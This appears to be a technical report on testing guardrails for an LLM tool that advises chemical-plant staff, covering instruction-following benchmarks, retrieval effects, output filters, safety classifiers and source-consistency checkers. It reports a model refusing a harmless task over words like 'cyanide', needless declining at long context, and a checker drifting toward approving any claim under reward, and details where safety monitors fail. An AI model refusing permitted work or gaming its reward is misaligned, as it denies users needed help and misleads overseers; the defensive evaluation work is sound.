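Developers tend to respond to each new failure by adding a rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested the limits of adding instructions with a benchmark called IFScale, in which 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When all 500 were required, the best models included 68 per cent of them.

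Newer models do much better. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test and found that current models were still perfect at 500 words. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 held 99 per cent accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused the task, apparently because the word list happened to include combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Such refusals matter to chemical plants because a site that handles cyanide can hardly avoid using the word in its prompts.

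IFScale measures the share of required words that a model includes, but a safety prompt works only if the model follows every rule that matters. Including a word is also easier than following a rule that governs the whole answer. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how often 15 models satisfied all the constraints in a prompt. It used 36 types of constraint that code could verify, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter. The rate fell below 50 per cent at seven constraints for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

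The average pass rate for a single constraint declined gently. With *k* constraints in the prompt, it was approximately

72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

The chance of satisfying all the constraints fell much faster, because failures on different constraints were nearly independent. Independence is useful in a stack of guardrails, but here it lowers the chance of a fully compliant answer, because a single failure spoils the answer. If a model followed each of the specimen's seven rules 98 per cent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all seven in about 87 per cent of answers (0.98⁷).

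Vasileva's constraints are harder and odder than most plant rules, so her thresholds do not apply directly to plants and are less informative than the pattern in her results. As constraints were added, compliance held up well for those that required only a yes-or-no decision and fell fastest for those that the model had to track throughout the answer. Asking the model to plan first made no difference. Letting it correct itself or make five attempts delayed the collapse in compliance by only one or two constraints.

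In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found a similar decline when five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Rules in the prompt | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 58.8% |
| 20 | 82.5% | 35.0% |
| 40 | 31.2% | 9.4% |
| 80 | 1.9% | 0% |

The layout of the rules rarely mattered. The one large exception was Gemini Flash, which did far worse with 40 or more rules when they were in prose or a table than in plain lines. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

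Models can break even a very easy rule when the prompt contains other rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length in 99 per cent of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 20 per cent when there were five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97 to 2 per cent. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test the whole prompt instead of each rule separately.

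### Long conversations

The supervisor may well ask follow-up questions as the temperature changes. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and checked whether 11 models, mostly open ones, kept following constraints on style and format. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26 per cent with one constraint from the start, by 38 per cent with three from the start, and by 63 per cent when users introduced the three one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12, 25 and 40 per cent in the same three cases.

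Accuracy recovered whenever a new constraint replaced the old one. This suggests that repeating the rules at each turn might help, although the benchmark did not test this. Kruthof found, however, that returning to the brief partway through improved compliance in some models but not in others. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also separates remembering a constraint from acting on it, and tests whether ordinary social pressure is enough to make a model accommodate the user instead of following the constraint.

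Models also perform worse when users supply the facts gradually, as people in a control room are likely to do. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance dropped by 39 per cent on average when the details arrived over several turns instead of all at once. Once a model had made a mistake, it tended not to recover. For a short emergency exchange, it may be safer to start a new chat with each new reading than to continue a long one.

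### What retrieved text does

Retrieval adds a lot of text to the prompt, which can weaken behaviour that a model showed without it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and random harmless documents.

All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer to the harmful question. The share of responses that answered it correctly rose from 6–26 per cent without documents to 41–91 per cent with these documents. When the documents were on topic but did not contain the answer, most models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, but Qwen-2.5-7B still gave them clearly more often. The models behaved most safely with random documents,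 partly because they declined for lack of information.

These are harmful requests, and the benchmark doesn't cover specialised advice or safety instructions in the system prompt, so it doesn't measure how often rule 4 would stop the cold-water remedy. It does show that a model tested without retrieval may behave differently with it. Retrieved passages also strongly affected the answers. On harmless questions, the models' accuracy rose from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent when the right document was present, but was only 20 to 33 per cent when limited evidence was mixed with distracting passages. A search that returns records from two plants is closer to the second situation.

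Rule 6 tells the model to admit when the records do not cover a question. Eliav's second experiment gives some support for expecting it to comply. Five models answered questions about a long invented reference text, including 5,760 probes about facts that the text never stated, and no model made up an answer. The problem was excessive caution. When a question contained a false figure that the text could correct, Claude Haiku never declined to answer with 2,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), but declined in 89.6 per cent of cases with 128,000. A tool that retrieves fewer passages may therefore be less likely to say "The records do not cover this" needlessly in an emergency.

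Eliav's result also does not resolve the supervisor's problem. The invented text contained no answer to the absent questions, but the supervisor's search returned a plausible answer in a record from the wrong plant. Rule 6 can work only if the model recognises that this record does not apply to her plant.

### Industrial questions

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models on 94 types of risk, and included "Industry and Infrastructure" as one of eight industrial domains. Nearly all the models did well on the industrial tier as a whole, but worse in areas such as autonomous action and scientific research.

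The industrial tier covers matters such as privacy, misuse, disinformation and physical or psychological harm in each line of business. A model can do well on these and still give 90 °C for 80 °C, so a good result does not assure a buyer that the model's process values are correct. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, so a plant that upgrades for better reasoning should repeat its safety tests.

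### The four faults

None of these benchmarks had a process engineer judge advice about a reactor. Most of them score whether an answer follows rules that a program can check, so an answer can get full marks and still be wrong. The evidence supports different expectations for each fault in the supervisor's draft.

A prompt constraint is more likely to prevent advice to bypass the trip than any other fault. Rule 2 requires a yes-or-no decision, the kind that held up best in Vasileva's tests, and firm wording helps. The model may still give advice that amounts to a bypass without using the word, such as raising the trip's set point until the peak has passed.

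Prompt instructions offer little protection against **the wrong limit**. A model that writes 90 °C while citing a record that lists 80 °C has made a copying error. Telling it to copy exactly may reduce such errors but does not reveal the ones that remain. McCauley and colleagues measured whether models resist requests to misreport a source, not whether they misreport it by accident.

A capable model has a good chance of rejecting **the cold-water remedy** if the prompt includes the specimen's statement that an ingredient reacts violently with water. Without that statement, rule 4 still requires the model to compare two chemistries, but the model may have information about only one.

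**The missing instruction to stop the feed** is harder to prevent than it looks. Rule 5 requires the model to go through the whole record and leave nothing out, but the nearest comparable requirement in McCauley and colleagues' tests had a compliance rate of only 68.7 per cent. The "Feed" heading probably helps more than the rule because the model has to write something under it, although it could still write "maintain current rate".

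## Tests of filters on the generated advice

An output filter can block bad advice after the model has written it, but only if the filter detects that the advice is bad. Developers use four kinds of filter, which differ mainly in the source of the knowledge they use to do this.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter applies fixed rules. Code extracts the actions, equipment names and numbers from the draft, compares them with a list of forbidden actions and a table of limits, and rejects the draft if it finds a forbidden action or a value beyond its limit. Extraction is harder than comparison. In the supervisor's draft, "90 °C" could refer to the reactor, its jacket or the cooling water, and the code has to determine which before it can look up the limit. A fixed format, such as the "Temperature limit" heading in the specimen prompt, makes this easier. Plant engineers have to supply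 the forbidden actions, with the different ways staff describe them, and the limits for each vessel at each stage of a batch. Someone also has to update both whenever the plant changes.

Fixed rules let through any advice they don't forbid, so a stricter filter allows only recommendations on an approved list. Engineers give each recommendation a number, a fixed wording and the conditions under which it applies. The model picks a number, code checks the conditions, and the user sees the engineers' wording instead of the model's. A system that recommends crash countermeasures works from such a list. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a chemistry review, also names lists of allowed actions among the controls for automated laboratories, along with screening for incompatible chemicals and hardware limits. The model can still choose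 the wrong item. "Hold the feed at its present rate" might be on the list for a normal batch but would be dangerous when cooling is failing, so checking the conditions is as important as having the list.

To train a safety classifier, developers collect texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe and train a model to estimate the probability that a new text is unsafe. They choose a threshold above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts but causes more false alarms. To train a classifier for a plant, engineers would have to label a large set of answers, including wrong ones that look right.

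An LLM judge needs no task-specific training. The developer writes a definition of unsafe advice, adds some examples, and gives the judge the question and the draft, perhaps with the plant's limits. The judge returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Engineers have to help write the definition. They also have to label a sample of answers, which takes more work, so that the developer can measure the judge's errors. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), for instance, the developers tuned a judge's prompt on conversations that medical students had labelled.

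### Hard and soft guardrails

Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, distinguish hard guardrails, which give a yes-or-no result, from soft ones, which estimate how likely an error is. They worked in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful side effects, and borrowed from medicine the idea of a "never event", a serious incident that proper barriers can completely prevent, such as giving a patient a drug known to cause them a severe allergic reaction. Developers can apply the idea by naming a few errors that the software must never let through and building a hard guardrail against each.

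The model translated Japanese reports of side effects into English. It was weak by current standards, and reviewers found drug-name errors in 59 per cent of 210 translations. The never event was a drug name that the model had invented or mistranslated. Code used dictionaries to find the drug names in both texts and sent the case for correction if a name appeared in only one text.

In a random sample of 20 cases, this guardrail caught every invented drug name. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the guardrail never misses one. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, 20 catches would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent. The guardrail also missed some misspelt names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation. A similar check on side effects found many mismatches even in human translations, possibly because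 the names of side effects contain so many ordinary words.

The two soft guardrails did less well. One measured how unusual an incoming document was, so that the system could reject anything other than a side-effect report. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The other measured the model's uncertainty about each word, but the model tended to be more uncertain about its accurate translations than its inaccurate ones. A plant that had staff check only the low-confidence answers might therefore miss inaccurate ones.

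Later medical guardrails rely more on language models. The one in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) combines a general safe-or-unsafe judgement with separate training in medical rules, numerical reasoning and locating the risky passage in an answer. A process-safety filter would need similar skills to notice that 90 °C should be 80 °C, but its rules and numbers would have to come from the plant.

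The never-event idea applies fairly easily to process safety. For the supervisor's reactor, engineers might list advice to defeat a trip, advice to put water into the vessel, and any temperature limit above the stored one. Each item would have a hard gate, a check that rejects advice containing that item however well the advice scores on other checks. The list has to stay short, because engineers must define each item precisely enough for code to recognise it.

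### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar material

Most published tests of trained classifiers concern harmful requests from users. They still show how a classifier performs on text unlike its training data, which it would have to process at a chemical plant.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a classifier called LR-GUARD. It learns from a larger procedure in which a model generates arguments that a request is safe and that it is unsafe, then compares them. LR-GUARD does this internally without writing out the arguments, which cuts the time per request from 9.8 seconds to about half a second. Islam and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different public collection of requests, and tested each version on all three collections. The table gives the share of unsafe requests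 missed, followed by the share of safe requests wrongly flagged.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 9.7% / 16.5% | 12.1% / 17.9% | 13.8% / 4.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.0% / 40.1% | 13.4% / 6.1% | 9.4% / 5.3% |
| ToxicChat | 27.8% / 12.4% | 37.4% / 6.6% | 14.6% / 1.4% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix raised false alarms on 6.1 per cent of safe requests from its own collection and on 40.1 per cent of those from AEGIS2.0. The version trained on ToxicChat missed more than a third of the unsafe requests in WildGuardMix. A developer could hardly have predicted either result from the classifier's score on requests from its own collection. All three collections deal with general harmful requests, so they resemble one another much more than any of them resembles advice about a reactor.

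In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) describe a much smaller classifier, LEG, which also highlights the words behind its decision. They tested it on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Depending on model size and training data, LEG's two larger versions wrongly flagged between 1.6 and 40 per cent of these requests. Chemical engineers use such words too. In a polymer plant, a "kill agent" is a chemical that stops a runaway reaction, so a filter that reacts to "kill" could block advice that operators need.

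LEG also shows how much a classifier can depend on a few words. Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words in each request that the larger version had marked most confidently as unsafe, and its F1 score on AEGIS2.0 fell from 87.8 to 37.8. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests caught with the share of flags that are right. The paper presents the drop as evidence that the highlighted words explain the classifier's decision. A filter that depends on such words could miss an error in plant advice such as 90 °C in place of 80 °C, because the change adds no alarming word.

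### How retrieved passages change the verdict

In a RAG system, the developer must decide whether the filter sees the retrieved passages or only the question and the answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested five language models as output filters on about 54,000 answers to harmful questions. Each filter judged every answer twice, once with the original question alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the question. The verdict changed in 8.4 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 15 per cent for the least stable filter. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64 per cent went from right to wrong.

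One passage was enough to cause most of the instability. In related tests where the filters judged questions instead of answers, harmless passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but made the filters miss some harmful questions. More reasoning reduced changed verdicts on answers by only about 1.5 percentage points in the one model for which the researchers could report it. Telling the filters to ignore the passages also helped a little with answers, but on questions it raised the proportion of changes that were for the worse in four of the five filters.

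The obvious precaution is to withhold the passages from a general safety classifier. A judge of engineering advice needs them, however, because the right verdict on "keep the reactor below 90 °C" depends on the record. If the passages change its verdict, the change may be a correction, so developers would need to measure accuracy with the passages present rather than simply aim for stable verdicts.

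### Has anyone tested wrong engineering advice?

There seems to be no published test of a trained safety classifier on engineering advice that is wrong but well meant. The nearest is in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, by Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026). They wrote 209 commands that people might type to an industrial controller for a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door or a filling station, then ran them through two widely available classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.

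| Type of command | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection (87): not flagged | 39% | 2% |
| Sets a value outside the allowed range (35): not flagged | 89% | 23% |
| Claims an approval nobody has verified (10): not flagged | 90% | 30% |
| Unsafe only in some states of the machine (28): not flagged | 100% | 57% |
| Harmless in normal operation (49): flagged | 4% | 53% |

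Llama Guard missed nearly all the commands with wrong values. Granite flagged far more of them, but it also flagged over half the harmless commands, so a plant could hardly use it to block commands. Both did best on requests to bypass a protection, where the wording itself shows the danger. Taukoor and colleagues do not call these figures error rates, because neither classifier received the machine's limits or its current state. Most developers who add an off-the-shelf classifier to an advisory tool would presumably also run it without that information.

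Some commands cannot be judged from their wording alone, however good the classifier is. "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when the mixing tank is at 40 °C and forbidden at 92 °C. A filter that receives only those words has the same input in both cases, so it can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Advice to hold the feed steady is likewise sound while the cooling works and dangerous once the cooling fails.

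Taukoor and colleagues then had four fairly small open models decide whether to allow a command. Mistral 7B refused 8 of 35 out-of-range commands without the rules and 32 with them. Mistral Small 24B refused every command until it was given the rules, and then allowed 31 of the 49 harmless ones. The rules alone did not help with 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was right in one state of the machine and wrong in another. When the models were also given the machine's state, they judged both cases correctly in 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but this was almost inevitable because the same rules had defined the correct answers.

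The test is small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and larger models may do better. The states they supplied were complete and correct, whereas a plant's readings can be out of date or wrong. Still, the argument about missing information applies to a model of any size, so developers should probably check what information a filter receives before they compare models.

*ADMITBench* (2026) offers a framework for judging industrial advice, though it does not test safety classifiers. It judges the recommended action separately from the diagnosis, which makes sense because a model can identify a cooling failure correctly and still recommend the wrong remedy. The check compares the action with a "plant profile", an encoded description that includes procedures and who has authority to do what. Plant engineers would have to build that profile and keep each version. A pass shows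 only that one action met one version of the profile, not that the model, the profile or the plant is safe.

### How many alarms are right

A filter that performs well in tests can still be wrong most of the times it flags an answer. Suppose an advisory tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are unsafe. If the filter has a sensitivity of 90 per cent (the share of unsafe answers it flags) and a specificity of 95 per cent (the share of sound answers it passes), it will flag 18 unsafe answers and 49 sound ones.

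| | Unsafe answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27 per cent. In general, the share of flags that are right is

*S* = *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*))

where *a* is the sensitivity, *b* the specificity and *p* the proportion of answers that are unsafe. On a test set where half the answers were unsafe, the same filter would have 95 per cent of its flags right, so a precision figure from such a test says little about daily use.

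Raising the specificity increases the share of flags that are right far more than raising the sensitivity does. About 65 per cent of flags would be right with a specificity of 99 per cent, compared with only 29 per cent with the original specificity and perfect sensitivity. If a filter instead had the error rates of LR-GUARD's WildGuardMix version on AEGIS2.0, it would flag about 393 of the 980 sound answers, and fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. Adding more filters usually makes the problem worse, because their false alarms accumulate.

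*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) found much the same in practice with medical advice. Clinicians considered 6.7 per cent of 120 answers from language models unsafe, while the main LLM judge flagged 44 per cent. The judge caught every answer that the majority of clinicians had called unsafe, but only 15 per cent of its flags were right. In a further set, enriched with unsafe answers, it still flagged roughly four safe answers for every unsafe one. These estimates are imprecise because each depends on only six to eight unsafe answers. Such a judge could help choose which answers an engineer reviews the next day, but using it to block urgent advice would be hard to justify.

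### Blocking, rewriting and flagging

Blocking is the safest response to a bad answer if the user can get advice elsewhere, but it also withholds any sound advice in the same answer. In the example above, blocking every flagged answer would stop 18 unsafe answers and withhold 49 sound ones. Blocking is then worthwhile only if an unsafe answer does, on average, more than 2.7 times as much harm (49/18) as the loss of a sound one. That condition is easy to meet for an engineer planning next month's maintenance but harder for the supervisor, who may lose minutes in which she could have stopped the feed.

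The message users see in place of an answer also matters. The railway tool in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* shows an explanatory message when it rejects an answer whose similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.5. Such a message is enough for a filter that only has to keep the tool on topic. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters that block dangerous medical questions before the model sees them. The user got a standard refusal with no clinical guidance, whereas the model might have refused and explained what to do instead.

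Rewriting keeps the useful part of an answer. The medical system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* is only supposed to take a patient's history and must leave individual advice to physicians, so a second component checks each reply and revises it if it contains such advice. To limit delay, the developers allow at most three attempts per turn. Revision works well there because removing the advice solves the problem. Deleting the sentence about the trip from the supervisor's draft would work the same way, but correcting the temperature requires the right number, and a language model that rewrites the sentence could introduce another wrong one. The revised answer should therefore go through the filter again.

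Flagging shows the whole answer and marks the part that may be wrong. It does the least damage when the filter is mistaken, but it relies entirely on the reader to check the marked part. If the filter marks "90 °C" and shows the stored limit beside it, she can check it in seconds. A general warning that the advice may be unsafe is harder to check, and if nearly three in four warnings are false, she may reasonably start to ignore them.

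A sensible arrangement would block the few never events that code can recognise reliably, and flag anything that depends on a classifier's score or a judge's opinion.

### The supervisor's draft

Advice to bypass the trip is the fault a filter is most likely to catch, because both a fixed rule and a classifier can detect it from the wording. Catching a disguised bypass, such as a higher set point, would require a separate rule or a judge that can identify the effect of the change.

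Checking the advice against a table of the plant's limits would catch the wrong limit, provided the code identifies the number correctly. A classifier or judge that is given neither the table nor the record has no basis for choosing 80 over 90.

The filter rule for the cold-water remedy has to specify where the water goes as well as the substance. Water inside the vessel would react violently with one of the ingredients, but the reactor may need more cooling water through its jacket. A filter that blocked every mention of adding water would block both kinds of advice.

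Most filters look for harmful text, so they will miss the omission of an instruction to stop the feed. A rule that requires "stop the feed" after a loss of cooling would catch the omission, but only if the software correctly recognises from the supervisor's question or the plant's instruments that cooling is failing.

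## Tests of checks against the source records

A filter can recognise a wrong temperature limit only if someone has given it the right one. A source-consistency check compares the answer with the records the search has just retrieved, so engineers don't have to write rules for every vessel. Newer models have not removed the need for these checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which tests models on summarising a supplied document. In its October 2026 table, the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

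### From answer to score

The software splits the answer into claims, each small enough to be right or wrong on its own. For example, "Keep the reactor below 90 °C and add cold water" becomes one claim about a limit and another about a remedy. The software then finds the source passage closest to each claim, decides whether the passage supports it, and combines the verdicts into a score. It withholds any answer that scores below a threshold.

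*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks answers to questions about company accounts against the company's filings. It sorts claims into six types, because a profit margin has to be checked differently from a statement about a regulation. For a figure, it extracts the value, unit, period and company and looks for an exact match in the filing's tables. For a ratio, it repeats the calculation. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and never counts an unverifiable claim as supported.

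A plant could match the value, unit, vessel and stage of the batch in the same way. Advice is harder to check than accounts of events. "Bypass the high-temperature trip" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and the developer has to turn it into a claim such as "the record recommends bypassing the trip when cooling fails". The claim must include "recommends" because incident records describe many actions that made things worse. A checker that looks only for a mention of a bypass may well find one that the record lists as a cause of the explosion.

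The usual score is called faithfulness:

*F* = supported claims / all claims

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and the records support all of them except a temperature limit. Its faithfulness is 19/20 = 0.95, which passes a threshold of 0.9. A wrong temperature limit lowers the score only as much as a wrong date would. Padding also raises the score. An answer of five claims with the same error would score 0.8 and fail, but adding 15 accurate, harmless claims would make it pass.

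Even when a check gives important claims more weight, an answer that misses one can still score highly. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, show this with a prototype that assesses a patient's risks before an anaesthetic. One language model plays the anaesthetist, others play specialists, and an LLM judge scores how well the anaesthetist's summary agrees with theirs. Coverage of the specialists' risks and treatment of critical items each count for 30 per cent of the total, and three other qualities share the rest. A summary that misses a critical item can score at most 0.4 out of 1 for critical items, but with full marks elsewhere it could still get 82 out of 100 overall.

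After a major miss, the prototype therefore also caps the total at 69 and calls for human review. This works only if one of the models has noticed the item. Clegg and colleagues cite bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable for years to high levels of oxygen. If the anaesthetist and specialist models both overlook it in the notes, they agree, and the score stays high. The judge is also prompted to assess whether statements are "factually supported", but the prompt defines neither the phrase nor the penalty. The paper reports no error rates, but its argument for calculating scores in ordinary code, where people can trace them, seems sound.

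As with filters, it is better to block an answer if any of its few critical claims fails the check, and to use the average score only for the other claims. The reliability of this gate is limited by how accurately the check judges each claim.

### Entailment models, LLM judges and exact matching

An entailment model is usually a small model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one supports the other. It is fast enough, and uses little enough compute, to run on every claim. An LLM judge can do the same task with more context. Exact matching uses ordinary code to extract numbers, units, equipment tags and record identifiers from both texts and compare them.

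*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) tested all three approaches on 1,500 summaries of sentences from scientific papers. Most of the summaries contained a deliberate error. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. "Other numerical errors" covers changes of less than a factor of ten (which would include 90 °C in place of 80 °C), values attached to the wrong thing and reversed comparisons.

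| Checker | Wrong kind of unit | Wrong by a factor of ten or more | Other numerical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a unit converter | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0 |
| Zhang's fuller set of rules | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.358 |
| Entailment model trained for the task | 0.923 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The code scored zero in the last column because it checked only for incompatible units and differences of at least a factor of ten. A plant's developer could easily make it stricter, but would first have to know about the gap.

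The trained entailment model accepted only 36.5 per cent of correct values that a summary had restated in other units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. Zhang raised this to 98.2 per cent by adding automatically converted examples to the training data. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a general language model, accepted 83.4 per cent without such training. At a site whose records mix Celsius with Fahrenheit, or bar with psi, a checker not prepared for unit conversions would raise many false alarms.

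The judges' scores are probably slightly too high, because language models labelled the test and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the disputed labels before being scored on it. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 47. Ready-made entailment checkers did far worse than every checker trained for the task, but the comparison is unfair because they output only yes or no, and Zhang's rule for converting those outputs into error types could never produce "wrong by a factor of ten".

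Exact matching works best on equipment tags and record identifiers. P-101A and P-101B differ by one character but could be two different pumps. Code can also confirm that the search returned every record an answer cites. But exact matching can be too strict. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, a rule that compared numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. One of the models in Clegg and colleagues' prototype rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as SpO₂, which a clinician would accept but simple code would treat as a mismatch. A plant would need a list of the names its staff use for each vessel and valve.

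Errors close to the correct value are harder to detect. Guo and colleagues' finance checker had an overall F1 of 91.4 per cent, but caught only 71.4 per cent of wrong values within 5 per cent of the correct one. On that evidence, 84 °C would be more likely to be missed than 90 °C. Hedged wording such as "approximately" produced about half of the checker's false alarms. A rule that matches numbers also cannot check quantities that are only implied, as in "let the batch run a little hotter than usual". *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) treats its count of such implied claims as a lower bound, because the count relies on a list of phrases and on matching words.

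A check against the source records could miss a negation, because "do not add water to the reactor" and "add water to the reactor" share almost every word. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) builds a test from such pairs, in which one inserted "not" can turn a true statement into a false one. Some training methods make a checker more vulnerable to this error. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a small model for checking claims. When the model was rewarded for correct verdicts, it drifted towards approving any claim that reused the document's phrasing. Zhang's figures include reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", but do not separate them from other errors, so they don't show how often a current judge would miss a "not".

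### Accuracy on grounding benchmarks

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The measure is balanced accuracy, as *HalluGuard* (2025) defines it:

*B* = ½ (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Progress has been slow. *HalluGuard* lists Qwen3-32B, an open model, at 77.6 per cent in October 2025, and *ThinknCheck*, with only a billion parameters, reached 78.1 per cent in April 2026. By November the best published system had scored 79.45 per cent and Hobbs and Hinson's 79.51 per cent. The uncertainty is about one point either way, so those two are tied.

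Hobbs and Hinson combine three commercial models from different providers. Models A and B are fast and specialized for yes-or-no decisions, and C is a general frontier model. The system counts a contradiction only when at least two of the three models flag it. The table shows the two kinds of error separately. The figures for C come from a sample of about a tenth of the claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
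|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Model B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% |
| Model C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| Combined system | 81.9% | 77.2% |

Even the strictest of these misses about one unsupported claim in five. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system and keep its code private, but they published its verdicts so others can recompute the score. The test's labels are public, so any of the models may have been trained on them.

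Splitting the text helped most when a long summary contained a single wrong detail, such as the supervisor's 90 °C. On news summaries, the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while model A caught 21. It caught several of the extra claims by reading the summary one sentence at a time.

Scores vary widely around these averages. On RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved passages, the leading systems score 87 to 91 per cent. On ExpertQA, where specialists asked questions from their own fields, they all score between 59 and 61 per cent. This is close to what guessing would achieve, and questions about a reactor are more like those in ExpertQA than like news summaries.

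At these error rates, a hard gate on every claim would block nearly all long answers, even correct ones. If a checker accepts 81.9 per cent of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 claims, all supported, has about a 2 per cent chance of passing (0.819²⁰). If the gate covers only three critical claims, the chance is 55 per cent, which is still poor. A plant that wants hard gates therefore needs better accuracy on its own critical claims than these benchmarks show. The most plausible way to get it is to have code compare the numbers and leave the model to judge the rest.

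Some evidence supports combining checkers. When models A and B both judged a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7 per cent of the time, though this covered only a fifth of the claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a cheap specialist model with a frontier model on 495 claims from the same benchmark. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary, the two were about equally accurate but made different errors, and a stack benefits from that difference. The sample was small, and some collections had as few as four claims of one kind.

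### Abstaining below a threshold

Developers often pick a threshold such as 0.9 because it looks strict. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, show how to derive one from a chosen error rate. Their tool suggests how to recover a computer network after an attack. At each stage a language model proposes *N* actions and predicts *Tᵢ*, the time still needed after each one. The consistency of the proposals is

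*λ* = exp(−(*β*/*N*) Σ (*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²)

where *T̄* is the average prediction and *β* sets how heavily disagreement counts. If *λ* is no higher than a threshold *γ*, the tool abstains and asks for feedback from a simulated copy of the network or from an expert. Otherwise it picks the action with the shortest predicted time. They used three proposals, *β* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 steps give *λ* = 1 and the tool goes ahead. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give 0.82, so it abstains.

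The proof concerns hallucinated actions, meaning actions that do not shorten the expected time to recovery. The developer collects *n* cases in which the tool would have chosen such an action and sorts them from lowest to highest consistency. For a target rate *κ*, the threshold is the consistency of case number (*n* + 1)(1 − *κ*), rounded up. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to land at any position among the old ones, so the chance that it lands above the threshold is at most *κ*. With 100 cases and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 96th value, and the chance is 5/101.

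The guarantee limits how often the tool goes ahead when its chosen action is bad, but not the share of delivered advice that is bad, which also depends on how often the model chooses a bad action. Nor does it limit needless abstention. It assumes that the collected cases and future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption that a new model, a changed recipe or an unfamiliar emergency would break. For a target of 1 per cent, the plant would need at least 99 confirmed examples of bad advice, and with fewer the rule always abstains.

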